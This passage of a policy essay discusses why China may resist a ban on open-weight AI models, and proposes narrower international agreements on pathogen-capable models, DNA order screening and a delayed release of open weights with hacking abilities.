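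Chinese developers also have a commercial reason to resist limits. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing power. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own chips, so K3 spread much further than it could have on Moonshot's alone. OpenAI and Anthropic have more computing power, so a worldwide ban on open weights would do them little harm and might remove their cheapest competitors. China would therefore have good reason to distrust an American proposal for such a ban.

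A narrower agreement has better prospects, because a pandemic would kill people in both countries. Governments could agree to ban the publication of models that give substantial help with pathogens, and to require every DNA company to check its orders. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already bans the weapons, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after signing it. Published weights are easier to police in one respect, because anybody can download the model and test it. But by then it would be too late to stop that model's release, so the agreement would have to require testing beforehand, and each side would have to trust the other's examiners. The chip controls that O'Gara and colleagues describe could eventually let countries verify some of each other's training without seeing the models.

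For hacking, an agreed delay seems more achievable than a ban. Developers could agree to wait until 12 months after closed models gain an ability before publishing weights with the same ability. In that time, defenders who fix 10% of their remaining flaws each month would repair 72% of the flaws they started with, compared with 27% in three months. But the first developer to break the agreement would win the customers who were waiting, so large hosting companies would have to refuse to host its model until the year was up.
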